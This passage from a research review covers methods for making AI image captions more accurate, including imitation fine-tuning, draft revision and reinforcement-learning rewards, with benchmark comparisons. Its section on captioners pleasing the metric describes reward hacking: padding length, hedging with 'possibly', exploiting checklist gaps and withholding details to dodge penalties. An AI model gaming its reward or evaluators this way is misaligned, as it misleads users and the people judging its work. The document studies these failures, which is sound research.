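Another approach, training a model to imitate better captions, doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on captions that Gemini-3-Pro had written for two million images. The model's average score on CAPability, which scores nine aspects of a caption, rose only from 69.0 to 69.5. It got much better at stating the camera angle (from 55.1 to 63.8) but worse at colours (from 74.4 to 71.0). Its average on five tests of answering questions about images fell from 66.9 to 58.2. The paper kept the image encoder fixed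 during fine-tuning, so the model could learn how Gemini writes but not how to extract anything new from a picture.

Hu and colleagues report similarly disappointing results from fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B on a collection of detailed captions. The model's descriptions became half as long, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.51 to 0.40 on one test set.

Captions improve with model size, but training matters too. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare other models' captions with those of Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge chose the captions of Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times the size, in 60.8% of comparisons, and those of an 8B model trained with the paper's new reward in 72.8%.

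### Checking and rewriting a draft

Some methods check the first draft of a caption against the image and revise it. *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RICO. An image generator draws a picture from the draft, then GPT-4o compares this picture with the original and rewrites the caption to remove the differences. The process can repeat. If the draft wrongly gives the woman with the frisbee a red shirt, the generated picture will probably show one too, and GPT-4o can correct the colour.

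Revising each caption with RICO takes a lot of computation, so its developers also trained a small model, RICO-Flash, to prefer the revised captions to the first drafts. In Krestenitis and colleagues' tests, this training raised the model's score from 61.7 to 62.9 on a benchmark of objects, attributes and relations. But its score on CAPability fell from 70.5 to 68.8, and it got worse at counting objects and identifying characters.

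Any such method depends on finding the errors. If a program rewrote every word that the best model in DetailVerifyBench marked as wrong, it would change nearly six correct words for each wrong one and leave more than four-fifths of the errors in place. RICO might do better because it compares two pictures, but drawing one of them introduces other mistakes.

Asking the same model again also helps less as models improve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues gave each model every question six times and estimated from the results how often four attempts would all succeed and how often at least one of the four would. For the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, these figures were 52.6% and 83.6%, so many of its mistakes were occasional slips. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they were 97.5% and 97.9%, so when it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong every time.

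A different model may not catch those mistakes either. Each question in the test has three close variants, and models often failed on the same one. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although people had checked that it was clear and followed the same logic as the others.

### Rewarding better captions

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes captions, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. A common version, GRPO, samples several captions of the same image and compares them with one another. If $R_i$ is the reward for caption $i$, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the caption's advantage is

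$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

If four captions receive rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, training makes the last one more likely and the first one less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were. The effect of training therefore depends on what the reward measures, and four methods use different rewards.

In **CapRL**, which Xing, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model that can't process images answers questions about an image from its caption alone, much as in CaptionQA. The reward is the share of questions it gets right, which encourages informative captions. A false claim doesn't lower the reward unless it affects an answer.

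**CCCaption** tries to close that gap. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, used four models to write a wider range of questions, about ten per image, for a completeness reward similar to CapRL's. For a second reward, a model splits the caption into claims and another model scores up to five of them against the image. The total reward is

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{comp}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{corr}}$$

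with $\alpha$ set to 0.05. (By this formula, completeness gets only 5% of the weight. The paper explains the low value by saying that hallucinations are rare, which would make more sense if $\alpha$ were the weight for correctness.)

**ClaimDiff-RL** compares the captioner's output with a reference caption by Gemini-3-Pro. A judge model lists the points on which the two differ, checks each point against the image, and records any errors in either caption and how serious they are. One version of the reward counts only the captioner's errors, while the relative reward also takes the reference's errors into account.

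**CycleCap** trains a captioning model by generating a picture from each caption with Stable Diffusion 3 and rewarding the model according to how similar that picture is to the original. This requires no questions, claims or reference captions. Krestenitis and colleagues used it to train four small models on about 83,000 MSCOCO images, without the dataset's captions.

All four methods led to measurable gains, though mostly small ones:

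| Method and starting model | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CapRL, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Questions answered from the caption (%) | 45.8 | 51.1 |
| CapRL, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correctness of claims (0 to 100) | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| CCCaption, Qwen3-VL-2B | Questions answered from the caption (%) | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| CCCaption, Qwen3-VL-2B | Correctness of claims (0 to 100) | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| ClaimDiff-RL (relative), fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B | CAPability average | 69.5 | 71.5 |
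| CycleCap, Qwen2-VL-7B | CAPability average | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| CycleCap, Qwen2-VL-7B | Freedom from hallucination (0 to 6) | 3.85 | 4.02 |

The table doesn't show which method is best, because the methods start from different models. Even the two CAPability results aren't comparable. Qwen2-VL-7B has a higher starting score than a 32B model from the next generation, so the two teams must have scored the benchmark differently.

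In Tang and colleagues' tests, CapRL's captions contained the answers to more questions, but their claims became slightly less accurate, which shows the risk of rewarding captions only for how much information they give. CCCaption improved on both measures, but its correctness rose by only 0.4 points. Qwen3-VL-2B, the model CCCaption started from, also scored its claims during training, so the reward could hardly teach it to recognise details that the original model couldn't.

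Removing one of the rewards shows why CCCaption uses both. These are the results on charts and on images of text:

| Reward used in training | Charts, questions answered (%) | Charts, correctness | Text, questions answered (%) | Text, correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
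| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

When the model was trained with the correctness reward alone, its captions for images containing text became more accurate but contained the answers to far fewer questions, presumably because the model left out text it might misread.

ClaimDiff-RL and CycleCap kept the image encoder fixed during reinforcement learning, so their gains must come from better use of information the encoder already supplied. On counting objects, for example, the relative version of ClaimDiff-RL improved from 44.1 to 49.8. This passed the 48.5 scored by Gemini-3-Pro, the model that wrote its reference captions and judged its output.

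### Saying less to avoid mistakes

The simplest way for a captioner to make fewer false claims is to say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports this effect after replacing its reward with a single score from 0 to 10, given by the same judge model. The judge's instructions asked for coverage as well as accuracy, but told it to penalise hallucinations more than omissions. The captioner quickly learned to write short, cautious captions, which contained fewer false claims but left out more facts. When the judge had no reference caption, the CAPability score for stating the number of objects dropped from 44.1 to 31.1.

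ClaimDiff-RL makes this trade-off adjustable, because it gives each error a weight. Typically, a matter of style counts as minor, an omission as medium and a false claim as major. If $E_A$ is the total weight of the captioner's errors, $E_B$ that of the reference's errors, $D$ the number of differences and $W$ the largest weight, the relative reward is

$$R=\frac12-\frac{E_A-E_B}{2WD}$$

In a variation on the frisbee photograph, the dog wears a muzzle. The reference caption mentions the muzzle, the blue shirt and a bench that isn't there. The captioner leaves out the muzzle and the bench. With the researchers' standard weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6, its caption scores 0.55 if it names the shirt's colour correctly, 0.41 if it names no colour and 0.37 if it names the wrong one. Naming a colour therefore raises the score on average unless the colour is more than about 80% likely to be wrong.

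If all errors have the same weight, the wrong colour and no colour both earn 0.33, so the captioner has nothing to lose by guessing. Heavier weights for serious errors make guessing less attractive. The researchers trained a captioner with each of three settings and tested it on 160 images with human reference captions:

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
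| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With each step down the table, captions make fewer false claims but omit more facts. The heaviest weights removed 0.86 false claims per caption and added half as many omissions (0.43). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a false claim would harm the reader.

These counts probably miss some errors. Gemini-3-Pro, which was also the judge during training, did the counting, and human experts agreed with about 87% of its labels. It found 1.52 false claims per caption from the final captioner when given the human references, but only 0.97 without them. Even after this training, 111 of the 160 captions contained at least one false claim.

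### Why captioners learn to please the metric

A metric can be useful for comparing captions and still cause trouble as a reward. Suppose that a metric's score is a caption's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both are normally distributed across the captions a model writes for an image. If $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are their variances, the share of a caption's measured advantage that is real is, on average,

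$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

If caption quality and the metric's error vary equally, half of a caption's advantage in score is real. If training makes the captions more alike, so that the standard deviation of quality is only half that of the error, the real share falls to a fifth, and the metric becomes a less reliable guide than it was at the start.

In practice, a metric's errors follow patterns, which is worse. A judge that accepts a certain kind of false detail will keep accepting it, and training will produce more of it. The stronger captioners that invented more objects after training for CIDEr were an early case, and the newer rewards have had similar problems:

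- **Length.** In Hu and colleagues' tests on one set of images, a CapRL version of Qwen3-VL-4B wrote descriptions about 85% longer than the original model's. By the researchers' count of facts per 100 tokens, the longer descriptions contained only about 8% more facts.
- **Vagueness.** The captioner in *ClaimDiff-RL* learned to write phrases like "possibly" and "A or B" to avoid being wrong. The researchers allowed one such phrase per 90 words and cut the reward by about 10% for each extra one, which roughly halved their frequency.
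- **Details outside the checklist.** Ji and colleagues describe a page with four columns of car listings and a caption that mentions two. The checklist for this image asked only whether the caption mentioned a grid of cars, so the judge passed it.
- **The wrong kind of similarity.** CycleCap worked best with a measure that reflects both the look and the content of a picture. When Krestenitis and colleagues used one that mainly compares structure, a small model's score for answering questions from its captions fell from 69.7 to 64.1, below where it had started.

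Tang and colleagues also found that when the reward was based only on questions, correctness dropped later in training while the reward kept rising. ClaimDiff-RL stopped all its training runs after 200 steps because performance declined with further training.

Testing a captioner with a different metric helps, but the metrics don't always agree. Hu and colleagues trained a captioner with separate rewards for the middle and end of a description. It beat the original model by 133 to 6 in pairwise comparisons on one set of images, although its descriptions contained about the same number of facts in 60% more words. Other measurements found fewer contradicted sentences, so the result is probably partly deserved, but the judge's preference for longer text could also have contributed.

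### Is accuracy a separate problem?

The best recent evidence for treating accuracy as a separate problem is Kelly and colleagues' finding that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers and that extra reasoning did little to help. Some of that 73% is expected, since 58% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* include an image. But people and models also had trouble with different kinds of questions. People were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%), while the models averaged 83% and 98% on those categories. Because the two groups didn't answer exactly the same set, only the order of the categories can be compared, and the results measure question answering rather than captioning.

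On the other side, visual accuracy has risen quickly in some model families. The table shows how often a model gets all four versions of a question right in four attempts each, for three pairs of models from the same developer:

| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic questions (%) | Visual questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8 | 30.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 73.9 |
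| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 69.9 |

All six models came out between late July and November 2026. In the Claude and GPT pairs, the newer model gained more on visual questions than on mathematical ones. Gemini 4 Carbon improved on mathematics but hardly at all on vision, so a better model isn't automatically a more accurate observer. (There are only 51 groups of visual questions, which makes these percentages uncertain by around ten points.)

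Stronger models also have a smaller gap between single-attempt accuracy and consistent success. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single attempts but got all 16 attempts in a group right only 63.0% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 97.8% and 92.4%. As with the PerceptionRubrics scores, most of this difference follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that gets each question right 91.2% of the time would get all four of a set of four right about 69% of the time, and a model at 97.8% would do so about 91% of the time. The smaller gap matters to users, but it isn't separate evidence that models have overcome a particular weakness.

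The claim that accuracy is a hard problem can mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each.

Uneven progress across visual tasks suggests that accuracy needs different methods. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that models found easy. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 37.2% correctly in at least one of three tries, and GPT-6 Astra 65.6%. Between the two models, the score for recognising shapes rose from 61.9% to 89.9%, but the score for counting rose only from 10.7% to 27.5%. Some of the counting questions involve details that no sensible caption would mention, such as 106 rings of the same colour. Other failures are closer to captioning. When asked to copy the misspelled word "cirto" from a speech bubble, GPT-6 Astra wrote "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times.

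The training experiments also support this reading. Imitating a stronger model's captions barely improved the CAPability average, while rewards based on separate claims or rebuilt images improved it by two points or more. These results show that the choice of training target matters, but they don't show that the existing type of model has reached a limit.

The rapid rise in visual accuracy between model versions, from 30.5% to 62.4%, fits Vinyals and colleagues' prediction that captions would improve with scale. So does the preference for captions written by the larger Qwen model. But the test results don't show whether scale alone produced the gains, because a new version may have had more data, a better image encoder, new rewards or all three.

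**Several findings suggest that the last errors are much harder to remove than the first.** In *Humanity's First Exam*, an AI judge classed 40% of the models' failed answers as near misses, such as a count that was off by one. In 16%, the mistake involved a partly hidden object. Such errors are hard for a judge model to notice, which makes them hard to train away. The reward also becomes less reliable as the captions get better. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the correlation between two judge models' counts of false claims was 0.65 for captions written before reinforcement learning, but only 0.45 for those written after training with the relative reward.

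Even so, none of these studies measures how much computing time, data or human checking it takes to remove each further error. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of 16 points over GPT-6 Astra on visual questions also shows that progress can still be fast when accuracy is already high. The third reading explains the known errors best, but so far the evidence for it comes from the kinds of mistakes that remain, not from measurements of the resources needed to remove them.
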